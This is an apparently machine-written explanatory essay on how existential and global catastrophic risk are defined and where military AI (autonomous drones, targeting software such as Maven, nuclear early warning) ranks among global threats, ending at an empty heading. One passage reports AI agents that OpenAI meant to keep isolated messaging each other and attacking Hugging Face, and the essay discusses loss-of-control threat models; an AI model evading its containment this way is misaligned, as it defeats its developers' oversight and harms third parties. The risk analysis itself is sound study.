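# Criteria for existential and catastrophic risk, and where military AI fits among global threats

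## Risk, military AI and the people who rank global threats

Global threats are dangers that could do serious harm across much of the world, such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Scholars, foundations and governments rank them, mainly to decide where money, research and political attention should go. Military AI, or artificial intelligence used by armed forces, is now counted among these threats, but there is no agreement on where it belongs. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good deal of it comes from the choice of measure, because a threat that has caused few deaths so far can still look severe to someone asking what it might trigger.

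### Likelihood and severity

Analysts define the risk from an event as a combination of how likely the event is and how severe its effects would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss, or the average yearly loss over a very long run of years.

One hypothetical hazard kills 1,000 people every year. Another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people, and otherwise kills nobody.

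- Frequent hazard: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year
- Rare hazard: 1/10,000 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year

The two hazards have the same expected harm, but a sensible government would handle them quite differently. Officials get new figures on the frequent hazard every year, so they can try a measure, count the deaths a year later and keep whatever works. The rare hazard has about a 99 per cent chance of not occurring in a given century, so nobody can learn by trial and error. Most of the work has to be done before the event, either to prevent it or to prepare to survive it.

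The likelihood of the rare hazard is also much harder to estimate. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss would be ten times larger, but a century without the event would still be about 90 per cent likely, so observers would learn very little from such a century about which figure is right. The death of 10 million people at once could also overwhelm the hospitals, food supplies and governments that normally limit the damage. After a large enough disaster, humanity might never recover, which is why some rankings put permanence ahead of the number of deaths.

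National-security analysts often split likelihood into two factors, threat and vulnerability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, a study of AI and global security, uses the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat covers the actors who might cause harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses in machines, institutions and human-machine teams that allow the harm to happen. Consequence is the severity of the harm, including casualties, escalation, loss of trust and long-term damage to institutions. According to the Federation, AI may raise all three at once by giving hostile states and groups new abilities, making systems harder to understand, and shortening the time for a response.

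The formula is best read as a checklist. In *AI in military decision-making*, a chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 risk report, the political scientist Denise Garcia notes that no risk framework for AI in military settings is universally accepted. Without one, any number an analyst puts into the formula is a judgement.

### Three families of military AI

Armed forces have used AI for decades, mostly for routine work. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, traces American use back to a 1990s program that planned the transport of troops and supplies. Present uses include maintenance forecasts, logistics and war games. The paper cites an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, with $38.8 billion expected by 2028. Three kinds of systems matter most to people who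 rank threats because they directly affect the use of force: autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, and AI in early warning and nuclear command.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The best-known recent case is from Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, where a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. The New York Times investigated the strike and reported in August that the drone had picked its final target without a human pilot. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, operators launched the drone, a mass-produced fixed-wing Molniya, towards the petrol station. Software on a small onboard computer, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, then chose the exact aim point. Before reaching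 the petrol station, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

This account rests largely on Ukrainian sources, whom The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* lists as military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. They belong to one side of the war, but they had evidence. Air defence officials detected no radio traffic from the half-dozen or so drones in the group. Investigators could also read the unencrypted computer modules, which held terrain images and code specifying the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from photographs that the modules were its Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that sells for a few hundred dollars, but this does not independently confirm what the software did on the day.

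There is also some doubt about whether the strike was fully autonomous. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) relays experts' view that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop to approve the strike. In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, instead considers the strike a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting, since people chose the petrol station and the software chose only the point to hit. She sees a better candidate for full autonomy in another Russian drone, the V2U, whose systems allow it to select and attack targets without an operator after launch. Versions that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest operator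 control.

Most drones with AI on board fall short of this. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a Ukrainian model that dozens of military units already use. The pilot flies the drone by hand, selects a target on a screen and lets go of the stick when a red flash shows that the drone has locked on. The drone then flies the last 500 metres by itself. Because a person has chosen the target, this is not an autonomous weapon in the sense above. Armies keep moving in that direction because a drone that needs no radio link is hard to jam. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, told NPR that a side that refuses to use AI for decisions will lose to one that does, because machines decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes or longer. There are no reliable counts, but McAuliffe judges from reports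 of their use that AI-guided drones still make up a small percentage of the millions that the two armies have deployed.

Decision-support systems are software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a commander, who makes the decision. A prominent current example is the Maven Smart System, supplied by the data company Palantir, which US forces used in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon started the underlying project in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains that Maven now combines sensor data, satellite imagery and intelligence on enemy troops, flags possible targets, weighs the available forces and presents a commander with options. It also includes Claude, a general-purpose language model from the AI company Anthropic. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington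 Post report, based on unnamed sources, that during preparations for the war the combined system produced hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 targets in the campaign's first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month, or about one every minute and a half on the first day and 430 a day over the month. These rates don't show how long anyone spent checking a target, because many officers work in parallel, or how much Maven contributed, on which the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely performed as programmed and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up. The worry is that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without much scrutiny, could turn human approval into a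 formality. Maven is also now widely used, with more than 100,000 personnel on the system according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

The last family is AI in early warning and nuclear command. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders and releases its own nuclear weapons. AI could enter this chain well before any decision to launch, for example in sorting satellite and radar signals, analysing intelligence or running missile defences. Garcia considers this the gravest risk in the field, because errors and shortened decision times could push leaders towards nuclear use in a crisis. Her chapter names no fielded system or incident, and she notes that states keep their military AI closely guarded. Counts of deaths and strikes exist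 for the other two families, but the public case for this one is mostly reasoning about how such systems would behave under pressure, which is harder both to test and to dismiss.

### Military AI and loss of control

Public debate often mixes military AI with a different worry, that a future AI system will escape human control and act against human interests. The Spectator's opinion column *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) mixes the two. It opens with the Zaporizhzhia strike, then gives the odds that AI developers put on AI ending or wrecking humanity. It then describes an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. The columnist concludes from these examples that AI outranks climate change as a threat.

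The odds in the column, including a median of one in twenty from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, concern advanced AI in general, not the danger from drones or targeting software. The Hugging Face attack involved agents doing something their developer did not want, but no armed force. In Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, Russian operators sent the drone to attack the petrol station, though it missed. Azhnyuk draws the same distinction when he compares his own products to calculators, no more likely to rise up than a warehouse of artillery shells. He sells them, so he is hardly neutral, and he does find it thinkable that drones will designate their own targets in some years' time. A reader's view of the one-in-twenty figure therefore does not settle how serious a problem military AI is.

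The Federation of American Scientists similarly distinguishes two views of AI. On the "normal technology" view, AI is a powerful tool that people and institutions can manage with effort, and the dangers come from brittle systems, automation bias and the spread of new abilities to more actors. Most concerns about military AI fall under this view. On the "autonomous power" view, AI systems may become far more capable than people, and the dangers include concentration of power and loss of control, with potentially existential consequences.

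The two worries overlap in at least three places. First, general-purpose models of the kind that worry the second camp are already inside military systems, as Claude's role in Maven shows. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed openly over the use of such models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Trump administration then barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology. Second, military competition rewards speed, which leaves less room for oversight. The Federation observes that weak oversight of a very capable system could make the system itself a threat, so that threat and vulnerability become harder to distinguish. Third, an AI system that escaped control would presumably be more dangerous if its owners had already connected it to weapons.

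### Who ranks global threats

The people who have thought longest about worst cases work in existential risk studies, an academic field concerned with threats to humanity's survival and future. The field took shape after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an essay on human extinction scenarios in 2002, and research centres at Oxford and Cambridge followed. Many of its members are drawn to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Vocal critics within the field want a broader approach.

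Foundations fund much of this research and publish their own assessments. The Global Challenges Foundation, for which Garcia wrote, issues reports that cover several global risks together. The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, surveys experts and decision-makers each year and ranks risks by their answers. Many governments keep national risk registers, which list possible emergencies and score them for likelihood and impact. The governments that assess the danger of military AI are often the ones buying the systems.

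Other communities approach global threats through a harm they know well. Climate scientists and campaigners work on damage already under way that will grow over decades. Development agencies and economists focus on poverty and inequality, which kill and impoverish people every year without any single dramatic event. To both groups, a ranking that favours rare, vast disasters can look like a way of pushing present suffering down the list.

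The disarmament community consists of diplomats, lawyers and campaigners who seek limits on weapons. States took up the issue of autonomous weapons in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The talks in Geneva proceed by consensus, so breakthroughs are rare. The AI accountability community is newer and looser. It includes researchers, advocates and technology workers who document harm from AI systems already in use and press companies and states to answer for it. In an early protest in 2018, more than 3,000 employees of Google, the first AI contractor on Project Maven, signed a letter against the work, and the company let the contract lapse. Defence officials and contractors are another group, and many see greater danger in falling behind a rival than in the technology itself.

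These groups can look at the same evidence, such as the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, the 13,000 targets in Iran and the secrecy around nuclear command, and still rank military AI differently, because they use different criteria to decide which threats are most serious.

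## What makes a risk existential

Existential risk researchers broadly agree that whether a disaster is existential depends more on whether humanity recovers than on how many people it kills. A disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people may not qualify if the survivors rebuild. But researchers have proposed several definitions, which give different answers when nobody can tell whether a loss is permanent.

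### Bostrom's definition and grid

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) first defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper classifies risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect (personal, local or global), and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. "Terminal" also covers damage short of death that permanently cripples its victims, such as a lifetime prison sentence for one person or the permanent enslavement of a people.

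Bostrom revised both the definition and the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Under the new definition, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". Bostrom includes "premature" because humanity must die out eventually, and he counts that end as a success if people first achieve a good part of what they could. He includes "desirable" because growing power is not enough. He refers to intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens* so that it would not count as a loss if our descendants evolved into another species.

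The new grid has five levels of scope: personal, local, global, trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity ranges from imperceptible to endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing. Genocide and an "ephemeral global tyranny" appear lower on the grid.

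Bostrom explains the weight he gives to future generations with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. On this view, a nuclear war is existential only if it causes extinction or a collapse without recovery. Bostrom excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan for this reason in his 2002 essay. In his later article, he suggests that one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually even after a global thermonuclear war. Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse therefore needs to explain what would prevent recovery.

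The 2013 article divides existential catastrophes into four classes according to how they relate to "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could feasibly achieve.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, stops progressing or goes through endless cycles of collapse and recovery.
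- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can put right. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines without consciousness replace people.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then permanently ruins them.

An observer could in principle identify extinction or stagnation without deciding what makes a future good, but would have to decide this to identify flawed realisation or subsequent ruination. Bostrom accepts that his concept of existential risk therefore depends partly on value judgements.

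### A dictatorship that might fall

A worldwide dictatorship with a small chance of ending is a useful test of these definitions. Suppose one government takes control of the whole world and stays in power using automated weapons, so it does not need soldiers who might refuse to fire. Humanity survives, but nearly everyone lives badly. The regime has a 10 per cent chance of eventually falling.

Bostrom's definition would clearly cover a global totalitarian regime that had no chance of falling. If the regime froze technology, the result would be permanent stagnation, and he mentions that surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might make overthrow impossible. If it let technology mature but put it to terrible use, the result would be a flawed realisation. A regime that was sure to fall within a decade would not qualify. Bostrom's 2002 essay describes a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years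 as extremely horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.

The 10 per cent case lies between these. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses a similar example to show that Bostrom's definition gives no clear answer. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it. But if humanity later escapes, it is odd to say that the takeover permanently destroyed its potential.

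Bostrom's wording eases the difficulty a little, because he defines risk rather than catastrophe, and he bases risk on what people can reasonably believe at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk. By the same reasoning, the takeover would carry a 90 per cent existential risk from its first day, whatever happened later. That risk is a strong reason to prevent the takeover, but it leaves open whether a catastrophe has already occurred.

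### Loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord trace the problem to the assumption that humanity either has its potential or has lost it. They define an existential catastrophe instead as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever people care about and want in the world.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, measures losses against a baseline in which humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. Let that baseline be 0, and let the expected value of the future just before the takeover be 100. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would be worth 5, and that if the regime falls, it falls early enough for humanity's prospects to return to 100.

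- Regime lasts: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5
- Regime falls: 0.1 × 100 = 10
- Expected value after the takeover: 4.5 + 10 = 14.5

The takeover therefore destroys 85.5 per cent of the expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not say how large a "large fraction" is. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable, since the concept is vague. The dictatorship is an existential catastrophe at the 50 per cent cut-off but not at the 90 per cent one. In Greaves's own example, the chance of overthrow is only about 1 per cent, so the loss is large enough to meet both cut-offs.

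| Chance that the regime falls | Expected value after takeover | Share lost | Existential at 50 per cent cut-off? | Existential at 90 per cent cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 5.95 | 94 per cent | Yes | Yes |
| 10 per cent | 14.5 | 85.5 per cent | Yes | No |
| 40 per cent | 43 | 57 per cent | Yes | No |
| 50 per cent | 52.5 | 47.5 per cent | No | No |

On these figures, automated weapons could turn a terrible dictatorship into an existential catastrophe without causing any more deaths. If the weapons cut the chance of overthrow from 50 to 10 per cent, the share of expected value lost would rise from 47.5 to 85.5 per cent.

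The answer also depends on how bad a lasting dictatorship would be. If the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling, the takeover passes the 50 per cent cut-off as long as a lasting regime is worth less than about 44. It passes the 90 per cent cut-off only if a lasting regime is worth less than zero, that is, worse than extinction.

Any cut-off would matter less if nearly all futures were either very good or almost worthless. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, a January 2026 paper, MacAskill and Assadi argue against this picture, partly because different groups may divide the future's resources among themselves. A regime between these extremes, worth 50 on the scale above, would destroy 45 per cent of expected value and still fall short of both cut-offs. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, finds a weaker claim more plausible, that most of the bad arrangements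 that could become locked in would leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it might have been. If so, borderline regimes would be rare.

The expected-value definition also applies to later events. If the regime falls, expected value rises from 14.5 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better. The takeover still counts as a catastrophe, but the escape offsets it. If escape instead becomes impossible, expected value falls from 14.5 to 5. This loss of about 66 per cent of the remaining expected value is a second existential catastrophe at the 50 per cent cut-off.

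### Humanity's potential

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, returned to the language of potential and shortened Bostrom's definition. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He does not mention extinction separately because it would also destroy that potential. For Ord, losing potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures, and he distinguishes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, such as a dictatorship that could never end. Whether the case with a 10 per cent chance counts depends on what "potential" means, and Greaves considers three readings.

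Greaves rejects defining potential as the value of the best future that remains possible, because the takeover would then destroy no potential. Even a 1 per cent chance of the regime falling would keep that future possible.

Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Suppose that united resistance would raise the chance of overthrow to 80 per cent. Humanity's potential would then be 81 (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 5), and the takeover would look like a modest setback, even if nobody expected people to unite. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are worrying because people will probably not act as well as they could.

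The remaining option is to define potential as expected value, which again gives 14.5. Greaves concludes that the best version of Ord's definition is equivalent to one based on expected value, and that using expected value directly is less confusing.

### Hindsight, evidence and chance

Greaves also considers a definition that works only in hindsight, or *ex post*, under which an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. The takeover was an existential catastrophe if the dictatorship lasts, because the loss is then 95 per cent, but not if it falls early. People living under the regime could say only that there was a 90 per cent chance that the takeover had been one.

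This fits the way people often judge events afterwards, but it can give strange results. If helping somebody across the road led, through a long chain of accidents, to a permanent tyranny a century later, the help would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little odd but not a decisive objection, since nobody could have predicted the result and so nobody would have had a reason to withhold the help.

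*Ex ante* definitions, which apply before the outcome is known, avoid this problem but depend on probabilities that people may disagree about. Suppose that the public has good reason to believe that the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling, while the rulers know that their automated weapons make overthrow impossible. The takeover destroyed 85.5 per cent of expected value on the public's evidence and 95 per cent on the rulers'. At the 90 per cent cut-off, it was an existential catastrophe only on the rulers' evidence.

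Now suppose that the public discovers the truth. Its estimate drops from 14.5 to 5, so the discovery seems to be an existential catastrophe, although it only revealed bad news. To avoid this result, Greaves uses a method from decision theory called counterfactual imaging, which evaluates the discovery by what it would cause rather than by what people should believe after making it. The discovery does not make the regime any harder to overthrow, so it causes no loss, and the takeover remains the catastrophe.

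Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities, which do not depend on anyone's evidence. In the example, the objective chance of overthrow was zero all along, so the takeover caused the whole loss and the discovery caused none. But it is hard to say what an objective chance is in politics. Greaves cites President Kennedy's view that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". Such a statement can make sense at the level of human affairs even if the outcome was already physically determined, but someone has to choose that level of description. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly the available evidence supports each outcome, but considers using objective ones reasonable.

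### Permanence

Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. She illustrates the need for this with a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all and then dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction, but the harm would be over within two centuries, whereas the dangers that worry researchers lower the value of the whole future.

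This condition raises some of the same problems as the dictatorship example. If "permanent" means that the loss never ends, a regime that eventually falls did not cause a permanent loss, and observers have to wait to find out whether a loss is permanent. Yet Greaves describes an unlikely escape as an existential catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. That is consistent if one judges permanence from the moment of takeover, when prospects for every later period have become much worse.

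Requiring permanence can also be too strict. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), the philosopher Torres points out that this excludes a civilisation that lies crippled for billions of years and then recovers. Suppose humanity has a billion years ahead of it, with value spread evenly over time, and the dictatorship is certain to fall after 900 million years. The future would be worth 14.5, the same as in the original example. Bostrom's phrase "all, or almost all, future generations" leaves some room for such cases, but a measure of lost value deals with them more directly.

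Recent papers on AI still use permanence to define existential risk, though not always in the same way. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates existential outcomes from those that people could ultimately reverse. Its example of an existential catastrophe is a nuclear winter that leads to a prolonged agricultural collapse. Under Bostrom's definition, that would qualify only if humanity never recovered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment, and does not place them on one scale of severity. A permanent dictatorship might kill very few people, so a count of deaths would miss most of the harm.

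*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes a narrower definition, under which "existential risk" would refer primarily to human extinction. It argues that both sides of the AI debate use the term loosely. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for instance, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. The narrower definition would be easier to apply, but it would exclude even a dictatorship with no chance of falling. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a regime that nobody can escape and that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe is the eruption, although humanity had lost nearly everything long before. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to use "extinction risk" for extinction and keep "existential risk" for the broader category.

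### Torres's criticism of the grid

Torres mainly criticized a 2008 version of Bostrom's grid, which had a single "transgenerational" level above the global one. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how far a harm spreads in space, while "transgenerational" also describes how long it lasts. A survivable genetic mutation that passes from parent to child does not fit on this grid, because it starts with one person and may continue for many generations. The label "terminal" was also a problem, because some of the disasters in that column were survivable.

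In a follow-up, *A New Typology of Risks* (2015), Torres separates three questions: how widely a harm spreads, how long it lasts, and whether its victims survive. Bostrom's 2013 grid had already replaced "terminal" with "crushing", but it still mixes the first two questions. This flaw matters for many lesser risks but makes little difference to existential ones, since a harm that affects almost all future generations must also be global. Torres also keeps permanent global tyranny in the existential category, arguing that it could rule out future lives worth living as effectively as extinction and would leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

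A deeper objection to "potential" is that people disagree about what would fulfil it. A transhumanist thinks humanity fulfils its potential by using technology to move beyond its present form, while an anarcho-primitivist might say that it does so by returning to hunting and gathering. Torres sees no fact that could settle the dispute. Bostrom answers that people who are unsure what a good future looks like have all the more reason to keep their options open. This is a good reason to prevent extinction or a regime that nobody can remove. It is less helpful when people disagree about whether a particular future is a catastrophe. A definition based on expected value has the same weakness, because someone must still decide what has value.

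### Historic mass violence

*Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to Bostrom's definition because it does not count genocide, slavery and the world wars as existential. The chapter calls this exclusion callous and close to rationalising the suffering of oppressed peoples. It quotes his remark that even the worst disasters of the past are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". It also argues that genocide concerns the whole species, because its perpetrators try to remove some ways of being human from the earth for good. The chapter quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecosystem collapse, relocation and cultural disintegration that others now fear from climate change.

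Bostrom's 2002 essay anticipates part of this objection. He writes that calling a global risk endurable does not mean that it is acceptable or "not very serious", and that the same event may be terminal for a persecuted group. In both of his grids, genocide has the highest ordinary level of severity and ranks lower only in scope. His definition would also cover the outcome the chapter describes, in which a genocidal regime takes over the world and permanently remakes humanity. The disagreement is over attempts that fail or remain local. These show that people are capable of such acts, which is evidence about how likely a worldwide version is, but they do not themselves close off humanity's future.

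The "mere ripples" remark is harder to defend. Bostrom adds that past disasters have not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. His definition does not depend on that claim, and a reader can reject it and still find a separate term useful for losses from which humanity can never recover. The chapter notes that most scholars in the field have since turned to the broader category of global catastrophic risk, which can include mass killing on the scale of the world wars whether or not humanity recovers.

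## How many deaths make a catastrophe global

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm across much of the world. Because the harm need not be permanent, the definition needs a threshold for its size, and researchers have not agreed on one. Their proposals range from one million deaths to a billion or more. California law applies the term "catastrophic risk" to AI incidents that could kill or seriously injure as few as 51 people.

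### Thresholds in research

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković gave an influential early answer in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book they edited in 2008. They counted a disaster that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, as a global catastrophe, even if it spared some region entirely. They excluded disasters that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake. They deliberately left the cut-off between these levels vague and saw no need yet to make it precise.

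Later readers have sometimes treated the upper figure as the threshold. Seth Baum's 2009 review of the book summarises the definition as at least roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. This is stricter than Bostrom and Ćirković's wording, which leaves open whether a disaster with one million deaths would count.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) explain why this vagueness is a problem for their subject. Most scenarios in the field would kill hundreds of millions of people, enough to meet any reasonable threshold. Weapons can produce cases that are harder to classify, with projected deaths in the hundreds of thousands or low millions. They therefore define a global catastrophe as an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people within minutes to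 several years, across at least several regions of the world. They accept that any threshold is open to dispute.

The definition's conditions on time and place exclude a civil war confined to one country, however many people it kills, and a harm that takes decades to reach a million deaths. The phrase "directly connected" allows a first strike, the retaliation and the war that follows to count as one catastrophe, but it is less clear whether a famine two years later would be part of it.

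Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines catastrophe more loosely, as widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global social and political order. An event that caused such disruption could therefore be catastrophic without killing many people.

Other researchers set the threshold much higher, at a tenth of humanity, now roughly 830 million people. Unlike a fixed count, a share adjusts for population. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's people, so it easily exceeds the 10 million threshold but falls short of a tenth. The Black Death may have reached a tenth, because the world had far fewer people in the fourteenth century.

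### Severity and probability on one scale

A death threshold does not measure how likely an event is. Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, combine severity and likelihood in a colour code for the public, policymakers and experts. They modelled it on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to communicate the danger from asteroids. The basic version rates the chance of human extinction in the next 100 years and matches each colour to a level of preventive action.

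| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Matching level of action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001 per cent | None | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001 to 0.001 per cent | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001 to 0.1 per cent | Major public programmes | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1 to 10 per cent | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
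| Red | 10 to 100 per cent | Rationing and strict state control | Failure to control advanced AI |
| Purple | Imminent | Extreme war footing | A crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis |

An extended version adds disasters smaller and larger than extinction. Its columns run from a global catastrophe with more than a billion victims, through the collapse of civilisation and human extinction, to the destruction of all life on Earth and then of every civilisation in the visible universe. Its rows show probability, and the row for a 1 to 10 per cent chance this century contains four risks, coloured according to their worst outcomes. A natural pandemic is yellow, nuclear war and synthetic biology are orange, and AI with goals that conflict with human ones is red.

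Turchin and Denkenberger put smaller disasters on the same scale because these can lead to larger ones. They assume at least a 1 per cent chance that a global catastrophe causes human extinction, and a 10 per cent chance that a collapse of civilisation becomes an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these figures by their estimates for two disasters gives a rough check on the colours:

- Nuclear war that brings down civilisation: 10 per cent this century × 10 per cent = 1 per cent
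- A 10 per cent fall in world food production: 1 per cent a year, or about 63 per cent over a century, × 1 per cent = 0.6 per cent

Both results fall in the orange band, which is the colour that Turchin and Denkenberger give to both risks.

The bands are wide because the estimates are poor. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a range of 0.02 to 7 per cent a year for an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Over a century, the probability ranges from 2 per cent to near certainty. Even so, if every such war brought down civilisation, the existential risk would be between 0.2 and 10 per cent, and the colour would be orange across that whole range. They argue that this is precise enough for policy, since an asteroid with a 5 per cent chance of hitting the Earth calls for nearly the same response as one with a 25 per cent chance.

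This scale is too coarse to help much in judging military AI. If AI in early-warning systems doubled the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war from 10 to 20 per cent, the existential risk would, on the same assumptions, rise from 1 to 2 per cent. The colour would not change, although most governments would consider the increase important. Military AI also has no entry of its own. The red rating for AI concerns systems that escape human control, and military uses would have to appear under nuclear war or some other conflict.

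### Two legal definitions

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk without giving a number, as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Act defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does, as the potential for human extinction. It also has a wider category, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which includes anything that could cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure.

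The Act lists nuclear war among its examples, along with "intentional or accidental threats" from the use and development of emerging technologies. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal disaster agency must coordinate an assessment with officials including senior designees of the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then report to Congress every ten years. A war that military AI started or worsened would fit the definition if it was large enough. But these provisions only require officials to study such dangers. They don't limit the armed forces.

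California's Senate Bill 53 has a very different purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law requires companies that develop the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents.

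Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the bill's formal name, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

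- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The figure of 50 was a political choice. An earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people.

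The law covers little military AI. Its definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so lawful use by American forces does not count. The exclusion does not mention foreign armies, so a developer might have to consider whether one could use its model in a way the law lists. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Software that runs on a small onboard computer, like the Zaporizhzhia drone's, would almost certainly fall far below this level. The law also places its duties on the developer, not on the army that uses the model.

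### Three events under each definition

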